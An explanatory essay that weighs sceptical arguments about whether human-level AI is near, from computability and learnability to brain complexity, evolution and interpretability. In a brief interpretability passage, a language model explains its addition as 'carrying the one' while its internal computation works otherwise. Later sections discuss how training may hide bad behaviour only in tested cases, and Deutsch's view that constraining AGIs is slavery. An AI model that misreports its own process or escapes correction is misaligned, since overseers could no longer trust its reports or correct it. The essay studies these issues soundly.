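# Is the human mind computational enough for human-level AI to be a realistic near-term threat?

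## What is the disagreement about?

Human-level AI means a computer system that performs about as well as people across most intellectual tasks, however it works internally. People disagree about whether anyone will build such a system soon, partly because they disagree about the human mind. Some hold that thinking is a kind of computation carried out by the brain, which philosophers call the computational theory of mind, and they see no reason why another computer could not do the same. Others reject the theory, or accept it but add that nobody knows which computation the brain performs. Some people conclude from one or the other of these doubts that the threat from human-level AI is remote.

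Set out in steps, the sceptical argument runs like this:

1. The mind is not a computation, or it is a computation that we do not understand.
2. If the mind is not a computation, no computer can match it.
3. We cannot build the equal of something that we do not understand.
4. So we will not build human-level AI in the near term, meaning within about ten years of late 2026.
5. So human-level AI is not a near-term threat.

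Step 2 is a separate claim from step 1, and a doubtful one. It is easy to overlook because it sounds like a repeat of step 1. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* treats "some artificial computation is thought" and "all thought is computation" as logically independent theses. Human thinking might depend on something that no computer has, and a computer might still reach the same answers in a different way.

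Step 3, the understanding-first argument, depends on a forecast, because today's ignorance rules out success within ten years only if it lasts that long. Step 5 covers only human-level systems. Anyone who concludes from it that AI in general is harmless for now is also assuming that a machine must equal people in every area before it can do serious damage.

So the question whether the mind is "computational enough" is really several questions:

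- Computability: could any step-by-step procedure produce what the mind produces?
- Tractability: could it do so with a realistic amount of time and memory?
- Learnability: could a machine pick up the procedure from a feasible amount of data?
- Understanding: must people know how the mind works before they can build its equal?
- Danger: do the answers to any of these settle whether AI will do harm in the near term?

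A "yes" to one of these questions does not imply a "yes" to the next. A procedure can exist but take longer than the age of the universe to run, or run quickly but be nearly impossible to discover from examples. A "no" on learnability would rule out machine learning as a way to find the procedure, but would leave open the older approach, in which programmers write the rules by hand.

### Computable, tractable, learnable

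In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary machine to define precisely what a person can do by following rules with pencil and paper. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* describes the machine as having an endless tape divided into cells, a scanner that works on one cell at a time, and a finite number of internal states. The machine can write or erase a symbol, or move one cell left or right. A fixed table determines its next action and next state based only on the symbol in the current cell and the machine's current state.

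A Turing machine can work out whether a row has an even or odd number of marks. It starts at the left end of the row in the state "even".

| Current state | Symbol in the cell | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| even | mark | move right | odd |
| even | blank | write "E" | stop |
| odd | mark | move right | even |
| odd | blank | write "O" | stop |

Given a row of three marks, the machine goes from "even" to "odd", back to "even", and then to "odd" again. It then reaches a blank cell and writes "O". The same four lines of instructions work for a row of any length, and no part of the machine understands what an even number is.

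Turing then proved that a single machine of this sort, the universal Turing machine, can copy the behaviour of any other if someone encodes the other machine's table on its tape. An ordinary laptop can do the same until it runs out of memory. Almost all logicians accept that Turing machines capture every procedure that people can carry out by rote. But this claim covers only rote procedures, and the sceptic disputes that everything a mind does can be reduced to them.

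A task is computable if some Turing machine can do it, given enough time and memory. *Will AI Succeed?* (Rapaport, 2022) states the same idea in terms of functions. A function pairs each input with one output. It is computable if an algorithm, a finite list of unambiguous instructions, can produce the correct output for every input and then stop. Some functions have no such algorithm. The standard example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. Turing's work led to a proof that no algorithm can do this for every program and input.

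Rapaport, a computer scientist arguing the "yes" side in a debate book, uses that example to set the standard of evidence. Computability is a mathematical notion, so only a mathematical or logical argument could show that some part of cognition is uncomputable, and he judges that no such argument is as widely accepted as the halting proof. He concludes only that there is no known logical or mathematical reason why AI must fail, and he sets physical limits aside. This does not show that a machine can do what the mind does, or what resources it would need.

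Whether a problem is tractable depends on how fast the number of steps needed to solve it grows with the size of the input. One can check whether any two of 100 weights are equal by comparing every pair, which takes 4,950 comparisons. One can also check whether some selection of the weights adds up to exactly a given total by trying every selection, but the number of selections grows much faster. Ten weights have 1,024 selections. Sixty have more than a billion billion, which would take a computer about 37 years to try at a billion a second. With all 100 weights, the same computer would need some 40 trillion years. Comparing every pair takes a number of steps that grows like *n*², where *n* is the number of weights, while trying every selection takes 2ⁿ. Computer scientists call the first kind of growth polynomial and the second exponential, and they usually count a problem as tractable when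 some method solves it in polynomial time.

Rewording a problem does not easily move it across that line. According to *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), switching between languages for writing down a hypothesis lengthens the description by at most a polynomial factor if the languages differ only in low-level detail, so exponential growth stays exponential. But these are statements about growth in general, often in the worst case. The problems people actually meet are limited in size and may be much easier.

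Learnability concerns how a machine gets its procedure, which nobody has to write out. A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical weight. Each unit multiplies its inputs by their weights, adds up the results, and passes on a number that depends on the total. Training automatically adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors on examples. The usual method, gradient descent, repeatedly calculates which way to change each weight to reduce the error and moves it a small step that way.

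The smallest possible case is a network with one weight, *w*, that multiplies its input by *w*. Suppose the only example pairs the input 2 with the correct output 6, and training starts at *w* = 1. The network outputs 2, which is 4 too low, so the squared error is 16. The slope of the squared error at this point is −16, which means the error falls as *w* rises. Gradient descent moves *w* in the opposite direction to the slope, by a small fraction of the slope's size. With a fraction of 0.05, *w* goes up by 0.8 to 1.8, and the output becomes 3.6. The next step takes *w* to 2.28, the one after takes it to about 2.57, and further steps bring it closer to 3. Somebody supplied the example and chose the form of the network, but no programmer typed in "multiply by three". Training a large network repeats this process with billions of weights, using an algorithm called backpropagation to calculate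 all the slopes efficiently.

This can fail even when the procedure is simple. A person who has the code can open a combination lock in seconds, but a record of a thousand failed attempts gives almost no clue to the code. A large part of the disagreement is about whether human abilities are more like the multiplication example or the lock.

### The mind as a computation

Warren McCulloch, a neurophysiologist, and Walter Pitts, a logician, gave the computational theory its first mathematical form in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (1943). They began with a simplified neuron that either fires or does not. It fires only when enough of its excitatory inputs are active together and no inhibitory input is. Its firing can be treated as a statement that is either true or false, so a network of these neurons behaves like a formula built from "and", "or" and "not".

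A cold object feels hot if it touches the skin for a moment, but only cold if it stays there. As a worked example, McCulloch and Pitts designed a small net that reproduces this illusion on paper. The net has a heat receptor and a cold receptor. Its "cold" neuron fires when the cold receptor has been active at two successive moments. Its "heat" neuron fires when the heat receptor has been active, or when the cold receptor was active and then stopped.

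McCulloch and Pitts also stated, without writing out the proof, that a net of idealised neurons with fixed wiring, given a tape and the means to scan it, can compute exactly the numbers that a Turing machine can. They showed that a fixed net could replace one that learns, but insisted that this equivalence did not factually explain learning. Experiments are needed to establish how closely real neurons match the idealised ones.

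Hilary Putnam brought the idea into the philosophy of mind. In *Minds and machines*, Putnam (1960; online edition 2010) argued that the traditional puzzles about mind and body also arise for computing systems. By 1967 he was defending functionalism, the view that mental states are defined by their causal roles and not by what they are made of. In his version, a mind works like a Turing machine whose next state depends partly on chance, and being in pain means being in a state with the right links to sensory input, behaviour and other mental states. A creature made of silicon could then share our mental states if its parts were organised in the right way.

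The theory now has three main forms. In the classical form, reasoning and decision-making are computations over symbols, similar in important respects to what a Turing machine does. Classical theorists mean this literally, but they do not claim that people are programmable or have unlimited memory. Jerry Fodor, the philosopher most closely associated with this form, proposed that thinking uses an inner language whose words combine into sentences. That would explain why anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John.

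Connectionists, who became prominent in the 1980s, instead model the mind with neural networks, which learn by changing their weights. Some connectionists want to replace the classical picture, while others think neural networks implement it. This dispute matters less to the question of AI than it may seem. The mind would be no less computable if the connectionists were right, because a digital computer can run a neural network and a neural network can carry out Turing-style computation.

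Computational neuroscientists represent the third, neural form. They build more realistic models of nerve cells and test them against recordings from brains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes the drawback that these models refer to specific biological properties, and so do not apply to a very different creature made of silicon. A neuroscientist can therefore believe that the brain computes but doubt that a computer could have a mind. To justify doubting that a computer could match the brain's performance, they would also have to show that the performance depends on the biology.

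Even people who accept the theory disagree about how much of the mind's functioning is computational. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind*, this is the main question, and the answer depends on what one counts as computation. The loosest definition includes any information processing, the strictest includes only step-by-step digital procedures, and some intermediate ones also include analogue processes, which work with continuously varying quantities. So two people can disagree about whether the mind "is a computer" while agreeing about everything a machine could do. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Computational Theory of Mind* describes the theory as among the most "influential, productive, and contentious" approaches to the mind.

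### Guerzhoy's five kinds of doubt

In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism in the Language of the Theory of Computation*, the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy (2026) sorts sceptics' arguments by the kind of barrier each one alleges. He writes about language models, which are programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. His headings work for any proposed route to human-level AI if "human-level language generation" is replaced with "human-level performance". The verdicts on particular arguments apply less widely. For instance, an objection to learning from text alone may not apply to a system that also learns from images or from its own actions.

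- Uncomputable: no Turing machine can do what people do. The physicist Roger Penrose argues for this from Gödel's theorems about the limits of formal proof.
- Intractable: a Turing machine could do it, but only at an impossible cost. Fodor argued that human thought requires a solution to the frame problem, roughly the problem of working out which facts are relevant when something changes. The exact problem is intractable in general. Since Fodor did not claim that people always solve it exactly, Guerzhoy classes this as an argument that human-level performance *may* be intractable.
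- Unlearnable: a computer could do it at reasonable cost, but could not learn it from a feasible amount of data. Guerzhoy puts here the argument of the AI researcher Yann LeCun that human-level language requires an internal model of how the world works, which language models lack. A claimed mathematical proof by Iris van Rooij and colleagues belongs under the same heading.
- Insufficient capacity: this type of machine cannot hold the necessary procedure, however long anyone trains it. The linguist Emily Bender and colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots", and Guerzhoy takes the phrase to liken them to n-gram models, which choose each word by looking at a fixed number of words before it. An n-gram model cannot add two numbers of arbitrary length. If the likeness were exact, language models could not either.
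- Category error: human-level performance is not a computational process in the first place. Bender and Alexander Koller argued that training on the form of language alone cannot, even in principle, lead to meaning.

Guerzhoy finds that a surprisingly large number of these arguments are about learnability, including some that sound much stronger, such as LeCun's. Mathematicians have shown that large enough neural networks can represent a very wide range of functions, so a network should be able to contain a world model. The remaining question is whether training on text would produce one.

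The finding deserves some caution because it follows partly from a rule that Guerzhoy adopts at the start. When a sceptic claims that language models lack some mechanism, he reads this by default as a claim about learning. He does allow several other readings. For example, he classes the psychologist Gary Marcus's argument that language models cannot reason with symbols as a claim about capacity or intractability, depending on how it is interpreted. The rule is still sensible, and it changes what evidence a reader should ask for. A claim that a machine will not learn something from a given amount of data needs a trial, which may come out differently with more data or a better method, whereas a claim that no machine could ever do it needs a proof.

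In one such trial, Bender and Koller gave GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI, the prompt "Three plus five equals" and argued from its failures that the task was beyond any pure language model. GPT-3, its larger successor, could do it, so the failure showed a limit of GPT-2 rather than of pure language models in general. Guerzhoy suggests that the gains from scale may not yet have run out, or that something like a world model may be learnable from text after all.

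Guerzhoy also replies to the claim of intractability, addressing sceptics who believe that the mind is physical. The Earth is a physical system, and it produced creatures that talk. If producing such creatures is intractable for any physical process, then either their appearance was an exponentially unlikely accident, or P ≠ NP is false. P ≠ NP is the unproven belief, held by most computer scientists, that many problems which look intractable really are. He thinks it is easier to give up this belief than to accept the accident. The reply has force against anyone who says that no physical process could produce such creatures with feasible resources. It is weaker as a guide to the next ten years, because intractability is about how the resources needed grow with the size of a problem, and the Earth is a single case that took billions of years and a whole planet.

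This scheme has no heading for two of the five questions behind the phrase "computational enough". The first is whether engineers must understand the mind before they can build human-level AI. A person could believe they must and still grant that human-level performance is computable, tractable and learnable, because the claim is about the builders' knowledge rather than any limit on the machine. Philosophers have long seen room for doubt about this claim. Rapaport quotes Donald Davidson, who in 1990 imagined someone reproducing a person's nervous system in a digital computer without any insight into why the result seemed to think. The second question is whether any of this bears on danger, which depends on what "human-level" means.

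### Human-level, human-like and conscious

Category-error arguments are often about what is inside a machine, but human-level AI is defined by what a machine can do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates the question of whether machines can think at all from whether machine intelligence can approach or surpass the human level. It also distinguishes "weak AI", the claim that machines can act intelligently, from "strong AI", the claim that such actions can be real intelligence. A sceptical argument about the danger of AI has to refute the weak claim.

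Human-level performance does not require a human-like mind. A machine might match people at most intellectual tasks while doing every one of them very differently. It might even fail Turing's test of passing for a person in conversation and still be human-level. But matching people at only one task does not make a system human-level. MYCIN, an early program that diagnosed bacterial blood infections using rules supplied by doctors, came close to expert skill in that field but could do nothing else.

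Some philosophers object that a computer can only simulate thought, just as a computer simulation of the weather makes nothing wet. The comparison is weaker when the product is information rather than something physical like rain. Rapaport gives the example of a program that composes in the style of Bach. The program really does write music, good or bad. Likewise, a proof or a chess move is the same whether a person or a computer produced it.

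Philosophers also disagree about whether a system without consciousness could have real thoughts. They use the word "qualia" for felt qualities such as the hurtfulness of pain. Whether a machine has qualia matters a great deal to what people might owe it, since a being that can suffer can be wronged. It affects the danger to people only if a machine without feelings would be less capable. A program that could find flaws in a bank's software could empty the same accounts whether or not it felt anything. The claim that machines without feelings would be less capable is a prediction about performance, and it can be tested.

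## Must we understand the mind before we can build its equal?

Someone can grant that the mind is a computation and still expect human-level AI to be far off, because nobody knows which computation it is. This argument holds only if AI developers must understand the mind before they can match it and will not understand it soon.

"Understand" could mean knowing how nerve cells produce thought, having a general theory of what thinking is, or just knowing which changes to a design make it work better. People often have practical knowledge without the theory. Farmers who knew nothing about genes improved wheat for thousands of years by sowing seed from their best plants.

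### The complexity brake

The best-known version of the argument comes from Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves. *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011) responded to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected the "singularity", when machines surpass all human abilities, in about 2045. Allen and Greaves objected that faster computers would only run existing software faster. They wrote that smarter software "requires a prior scientific understanding of the foundations of human cognition", and that science had barely begun to develop this understanding.

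They also gave a reason to expect slow progress, which they called the complexity brake. As scientists go deeper into a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge and their theories become more complicated, so each step is harder than the one before. Big discoveries about the brain also arrive irregularly, which does not fit Kurzweil's smooth exponential curves.

*Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, by the AI forecasting group AI Impacts, breaks Allen and Greaves's argument into premises and lists three ways to get the software: understand the brain in detail, duplicate a brain, or create something equivalent from scratch. The complexity brake applies most directly to the first. Duplication fails, on their argument, because a scan shows how a brain is put together but not how its parts behave. Against building from scratch, Allen and Greaves argued that AI research looked far from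 succeeding, that it did not seem to be speeding up, and that the complexity brake would slow it too. The first two points were judgements about the field in 2011 and, unlike a claim about the nature of understanding, can go out of date.

AI Impacts found the claims about speed too vague to assess. Even if progress is slow and much work remains, that doesn't establish whether the work will be finished by a particular year. If breakthroughs come unpredictably, Kurzweil cannot count on one in 2045, nor can Allen and Greaves be sure that none will come before then.

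Kurzweil replied within days, and the blog post *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) reprints long passages from both sides. Allen had described every structure and circuit in the brain as unique. Kurzweil answered that this was impossible because the brain's design has to fit in our DNA. The human genome has about three billion letters, each carrying two bits, so it holds roughly 750 million bytes. Kurzweil put the design information at only tens of millions of bytes. The brain has some 100 trillion connections, so the same patterns must repeat on a vast scale.

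This limits how long the description of a newborn brain can be, but a short description can still be hard to find, as a lock's combination is, or hard to understand. Kurzweil makes a more useful point almost in passing, which is that experience supplies much of what an adult brain contains, and an AI system can also learn from experience. A builder would then need to supply only the part that is not learned.

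Kurzweil partly accepted the first premise. He agreed that researchers needed to understand how individual types of neuron work and how the brain's modules connect, and he hoped to borrow methods from the brain. But he observed that much of AI had progressed without significant insight into how the brain does similar things. The blogger sided with Allen and warned that modelling networks of neurons and then vastly enlarging the model would be a "dead end trap".

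### Deutsch's missing theory

David Deutsch, a physicist and pioneer of quantum computing, argues that we must understand the mind before we can build its equal, and his argument does not depend on neuroscience. He makes it in *Creative Blocks*, an essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) carries in abridged form. Deutsch accepts that the mind is computable. He argues that a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can emulate whatever the laws of physics require a physical object to do, in as much detail as anyone likes. The brain is a physical object, so he concludes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) must be possible. By AGI he means a program with every cognitive ability characteristic of people.

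Yet in 2012 Deutsch thought that the field had made no progress towards AGI in sixty years, and he blamed bad philosophy. In his view, people differ from everything else we know of because they can create new explanations. He follows the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that people form theories by guessing and then criticising their guesses, rather than by extracting them from observations. No list of measurements of falling apples contains the idea that space-time is curved, so somebody had to conjecture it. Deutsch compares engineers who think of an AGI as a machine for turning experiences, rewards and punishments into ideas to doctors who try to cure infections by balancing the humours. He thinks they need a theory of how minds create knowledge before they can say what the program should do.

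In a passage quoted in a LessWrong discussion of *Creative blocks*, Deutsch adds that nobody can specify this ability the way programmers specify other things. He has a point. The developers of a tax program can write down what it should output for a given income, but nobody can write down the correct theory of quantum gravity as a program's target output without already having the theory.

People can often recognise a good answer that they could not have produced. A proof checker can confirm a proof that took a mathematician ten years to find, and an experiment can test a theory that the experimenter would never have thought of. Training can use such checks to measure success, so the lack of a specification does not by itself rule out training as a route to human-level AI. Deutsch would need another reason to conclude that training could never produce conjecture and criticism.

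David Deutsch has since agreed that passing one test would be convincing evidence of general intelligence. In a conversation that SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI* dates to 24 September 2025, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, raised the possibility that language models might solve quantum gravity. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports that the test, which Altman proposed, is for a future "GPT-8" to solve the problem and explain why it chose that problem and how it reached the solution. If a descendant of today's language models passed before anyone had worked out a theory of creativity, the theory would turn out not to have been a prerequisite.

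Deutsch's argument also gives little support to the view that human-level AI is far off. He points out that humans have the crucial ability and apes do not, so the information needed for it must lie in the relatively few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. He therefore finds it plausible that "just a single idea" separates us from AGI, though it would have to be one of the best ideas ever. The summary of an undated talk he gave at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence describes AGI as very hard, with no sign that it is imminent. But nobody can predict whether the missing idea will come soon or much later.

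A more basic difficulty is that if those few differences in DNA account for human creativity, then evolution produced them without a theory of creativity.

### Evolution managed without a theory

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that understanding intelligence cannot be necessary for producing it, whether or not it helps, because natural selection produced human intelligence without understanding it. They make this argument in *What makes you think people can build superhuman AI*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

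This reply works against the claim that understanding the mind is strictly necessary. Others have used evolution to argue for a stronger conclusion, that human-level AI is likely fairly soon. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) examines such arguments from the philosopher David Chalmers and the roboticist Hans Moravec. Chalmers argues that evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical means, and that if evolution can do it, we probably can too, before long.

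Shulman and Bostrom find a gap in that inference. Intelligence might evolve readily wherever there is life, or it might take such extraordinary luck that only one living planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ ever produces it. Either way, anyone who asks the question must live on a planet where intelligence evolved. Because of this observation selection effect, we would find that intelligence evolved here under either hypothesis, so the fact that it did is not evidence for one over the other.

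Philosophers disagree about whether our own existence is evidence that intelligence evolves easily. Suppose there are a million planets with life, and 900,000 of them produce observers if intelligence evolves easily, but only one does if it is very hard. People who accept the self-indication assumption take their own existence as evidence that there are many observers, so they would multiply the odds in favour of easy evolution by 900,000. People who prefer the self-sampling assumption reason as if they were picked at random from whatever observers there are. That pick comes from a planet with intelligent life in either case, so the odds don't change. Shulman and Bostrom note that the first approach supports easy evolution almost before anyone has looked at the biology, which some readers will find hard to accept.

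Other animals provide evidence that does not depend so heavily on settling this. Humans could have existed whether or not octopuses became clever, so the selection effect does not guarantee clever octopuses. In slides hosted by MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Shulman points out that octopuses, crows and elephants all evolved considerable intelligence from a common ancestor that resembled a flatworm. Evolving that much intelligence therefore seems to have been relatively easy. But the step from the intelligence of a crow or chimpanzee to that of a human may have been the hard one, or the flatworm-like ancestor may, by great luck, have had a nervous system that was easy to extend. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the evidence is still compatible with intelligence being exceedingly hard to evolve. But it rules out many of the ways that could have been true, and so should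 make us somewhat more confident that human-level AI is feasible.

Even if evolution produced the human mind only through extreme luck, it did so without understanding anything, so the selection effect doesn't support the claim that builders must understand the mind. It does weaken the inference from "it happened once" to "we can do it soon".

The cost of copying evolution's method weakens that step further. Shulman and Bostrom estimate how much computing it would take to rerun the evolution of nervous systems:

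- There are about 10¹⁹ insects alive. At 100,000 neurons each, the number in a fruit fly, they have 10²⁴ neurons between them.
- Other animals might raise the total to 10²⁵.
- Nervous systems are less than a billion years old. To get through a billion years of evolution in one year, the simulation would have to run a billion times faster than life.
- Simulating one neuron in real time takes about 1,000 operations a second with a very simple model. A detailed model takes up to ten billion or so, and a model that lumps neurons together may need only a few.

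Their result was between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s (arithmetic operations per second), although multiplying their figures gives a low end of about 10³⁴. The most powerful supercomputer at the time reached 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. They calculated that even another century of improvement at the recent rate would not close the gap.

An engineer could avoid much of this computation. Much of evolution's work went into things like immune systems, the same lethal mutations kept recurring, and selection was never for intelligence alone. Shulman and Bostrom say the reduction could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude "for aught we know". With that much uncertainty, the calculation cannot support a forecast of success within ten years, and it cannot support a forecast of failure either, because nobody has to use evolution's method. A mutation changes an organism more or less at random, and selection then shows only whether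 the result did well, whereas gradient descent finds a useful direction of change for every weight at once.

### What the Wright brothers had to know

Aeroplanes are the usual example of a machine that matches a living thing without copying it. In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), Kokotajlo uses them to attack a family of arguments from the brain's complexity. He imagines someone in the late 1800s who doubts that people will soon build flying machines. This sceptic could have pointed out that birds flap and the proposed machines do not, that nobody knew how birds soar or steer, and that evolution took billions of generations to make a bird. These objections were largely correct, but aeroplanes arrived soon afterwards.

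Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, also explains why a complicated brain is poor evidence that intelligence needs complicated design. Suppose a simple network ten times the size of a human brain, trained for ten times as long, could do everything a person can. Evolution would still not have produced one. A brain that size would use ten times the energy and would not fit through the birth canal, and an animal with a tenfold childhood would probably be eaten before it grew up. Evolution would instead have favoured a smaller brain full of specialised tricks and instincts. So we would find the brain mysterious and intricate whether or not a simple design could match it.

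Kokotajlo argues that engine technology determined when powered flight became possible. He had a research assistant collect figures for the power and weight of historical engines, and found that powered flight arrived at about the time engines matched bird muscle in power for their weight. He concludes that insight and experiment decided who would fly first, but not in which decade. He suggests that the corresponding quantities for AI are the size of a network and the length of its training.

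The history of the Wright brothers only partly fits this. Their gliders of 1900 and 1901 produced much less lift than they had expected from published tables, so they built a wind tunnel, tested about 200 small wings, and made better tables. Before fitting an engine, they also worked out how to keep a glider balanced by twisting its wings and adding a movable rudder. Their rival Samuel Langley had an engine with roughly four times the power of theirs and not much more weight, but his aircraft was poorly designed. It fell into the Potomac twice in the autumn of 1903, the second time nine days before the Wrights flew.

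Kokotajlo could accept all of this. He claims that more power makes it easier to find a design that works, not that a failed design will work if someone makes it bigger. He says a more powerful engine would not have rescued Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine. On that view, somebody would have flown within a few years even if the Wrights had never worked on flight. That is plausible, but it rests on one invention, and Kokotajlo calls the precedent weak evidence. He would like someone to study other cases in which people tried to build something with an obvious counterpart in nature.

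The Wrights did need some understanding of flight, including reliable measurements of how a wing's shape affects its lift, and a method of control. They did not need a full account of bird anatomy or a mathematical theory of the wing, which became good enough to design with only years later. Allen and Greaves used birds to make the opposite point. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* relates their argument that a diagram of a bird's anatomy is not enough to simulate its flight. They were right about that, but the Wrights were trying to build an aircraft rather than simulate a bird.

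The nearest equivalents of wind-tunnel tables in AI are measurements of how a network's performance changes with its size, training data and training method. Developers can gather these by experiment and interpret them without a theory of the mind.

Kokotajlo thinks the sceptical argument would be respectable if the sceptic named a property of the brain, showed that AI probably needs it, and showed that engineers are unlikely to find it soon. His example is the ability to learn from little data. A system that needed far more experience than a person does could not learn to run a company, because the world would change or its mistakes would ruin the company before it had learned enough. If larger networks become more data-efficient too slowly, and decades of research have not found how to learn from as little data as people do, another decade may not be enough either. Kokotajlo thinks this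 is a good argument, but he has not verified its premises and suspects that some are false. He adds that someone in 1895 could have argued just as plausibly that aeroplanes would have to be as energy-efficient as birds.

His target is "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world on a very large scale. He notes that such a system could still be worse than people in some respects. The sceptic therefore has to show that the property machines lack affects how dangerous they are, which is harder than showing that only people have it.

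### Learning algorithms and what they learn

Some of Allen's first critics denied that we must understand the mind to build its equal. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, argued that scanning technology lets people model and simulate systems they do not understand. Allen and Greaves had the fair answer that a brain scan is of little use to someone who does not know what the brain's parts do. But developers of neural networks used a different method. Yudkowsky and Soares write that AI has achieved its recent feats through gradient descent, which does not require anyone to understand intelligence.

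Developers choose the form of the network, the data and the measure of error, and they know exactly how the weights change, so "does not require" is too strong if it means that they know nothing. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, distinguishes understanding a learning algorithm from understanding what it learns, which people tend to confuse. An engineer may need to understand the algorithm to build a system, but can build it without understanding what it learns.

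Byrnes applies this to the brain in *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*. He suspects that brains do some useful things in ways that are impossible in practice to understand. One of his reasons is an experiment that Adrian Thompson published in 1996. Thompson used simulated evolution to configure a reprogrammable chip to tell a low tone from a high one. The finished circuit worked, but it relied on components that weren't wired to the rest. No human would have designed it, and Thompson didn't need to understand it to produce it.

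If much of the brain is like that, explaining an adult brain in full could take centuries, but finding the algorithm by which it learns might be a far smaller job. Neuroscience could still help with that. The Future of Life Institute's *Brain-like AGI and why it's Dangerous (with Steven Byrnes)* (2025), a podcast interview, covers why methods inspired by the brain might be the most plausible route to AGI. A sceptic can therefore argue more modestly that today's learning algorithms are missing something, and that we must understand the brain's own algorithm to find it. This claim is much narrower than "nobody understands the mind", and one good discovery could remove the obstacle.

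A very small network shows how different the two kinds of understanding can be. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues trained the network to add modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours. For example, 100 plus 50 is 150, which goes once round the clock and leaves 37. They gave the network the right answers for about 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, but no method for working them out.

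At first, the network only memorised the training pairs, so it answered those correctly and did badly on the others. The researchers kept training it on the same pairs, and after thousands more steps its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose sharply until it was almost perfect. They then analysed the weights to find out what the network was doing.

It was using trigonometry. Imagine the 113 numbers spaced evenly around a circle, so that each number corresponds to an angle. To add two numbers, one can add their angles, and going past the top of the circle takes care of the 113 automatically. The network represented each input by the sine and cosine of its angle. Call the two angles *x* and *y*. It combined them using an identity from school mathematics, along with the matching one for sines:

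cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

It then gave each possible answer, with angle *z*, the score cos(*x* + *y* − *z*). The correct answer's angle matched *x* + *y*, so it got the highest possible score, cos(0) = 1.

On a single circle, neighbouring numbers would be only 3.2 degrees apart, so an answer that was wrong by one would score 0.998, almost the same as the correct answer's 1. The network solved this problem by using several circles at once, with the numbers in a different order on each. If counting up by one moves 41 places around the circle, for instance, an answer that is wrong by one lands 131 degrees away and scores −0.65. Only the correct answer scores 1 on every circle, so it has the highest total by a clear margin when the network adds up the scores.

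Nanda and his colleagues used a standard learning algorithm that they understood in full before they started. Nothing in it involved circles or cosines. They discovered how the network added only by taking it apart after it had learned to add.

With large models, that second stage has hardly begun. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced some of the computation inside the company's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. To add 36 and 59, the model estimated the total along one path and worked out the last digit along another. When asked how it got the answer, it described carrying the one, as taught in school. The researchers got satisfying insight from their method on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even their successes explained only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

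People have built systems with a wide range of abilities before understanding how they work. This does not prove that the same approach will reach human level. A sceptic can still say that understanding is unnecessary for arithmetic or translation but essential for the abilities AI still lacks. That claim needs its own argument, because existing systems are counterexamples to the general principle that we cannot build what we do not understand.

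### Prediction and control

Not understanding a system makes it harder to predict. The modular-addition network answered its training pairs perfectly both when it had only memorised them and later, when it could add, so nobody could have told from those answers alone which it was doing. A computer can find out by checking all 12,769 pairs in a moment, but nobody can check every input that a large language model might receive. Developers have to infer how a model will behave in new situations from how it behaved in tests, and they often cannot say which procedure produced the good results.

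Not understanding a system also makes it harder to control. A programmer can change a bad rule in a hand-written program, but a developer who finds bad behaviour in a neural network usually has to train it further and test it again. If the behaviour stops, the training may have removed its cause, or may only have stopped the behaviour in the situations that the tests cover.

Unpredictability is a nuisance in a program that sorts holiday photographs but a serious danger in one that can break into computer networks. Our ignorance of the mind would protect us only if the understanding-first argument were sound, because then it would keep powerful systems from being built. If the argument fails, the same ignorance makes those systems more dangerous. Someone who gives the argument a one-half chance of being sound should therefore not feel half reassured, because our ignorance makes the outcome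 worse if the argument is wrong.

Understanding the mind might not let us control the minds we build, either. Deutsch thinks that a mind unable to break its built-in constraints would not be creative, and so would not be an AGI. He considers trying to impose such constraints a form of slavery. He does not regard AGIs as a special threat, because he sees the contest between good and evil ideas as much older than computers. But he also says that one exceptionally creative person can be thousands of times as productive as most people, and can do enormous harm. If he is right, the theory he wants would let people build such minds without letting them guarantee how those minds behave.

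Early aviators learned that a glider could fly well and still be hard to control. Otto Lilienthal, a German engineer, made about 2,000 glides on wings that lifted him well, steering by shifting his weight. In 1896 his glider pitched out of control, and he died of his injuries the next day. The Wrights studied his work and decided that control was the main unsolved problem, so they spent years on gliders before adding an engine. Developers of large neural networks have mostly worked in the opposite order, making the systems more powerful first and studying how they work afterwards.

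## Is matching the mind's inputs and outputs enough?

People can judge a colleague's work without knowing what goes on in the colleague's brain. The input-output framing treats the whole mind in that way. Signals reach the brain from the eyes, ears, skin and other senses, and the brain sends signals to the muscles. If *h* stands for everything a person has taken in so far, some function *f* links it to what the person does next:

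next output = *f*(*h*)

The whole history has to go into *h* because a person's response depends on more than the latest input. The answer to "What did I just ask you?" depends on what was asked before, and an engineer who has read the manual responds to a broken boiler differently from one who has not. People are also inconsistent, so *f* should give a probability for each possible response rather than one fixed response.

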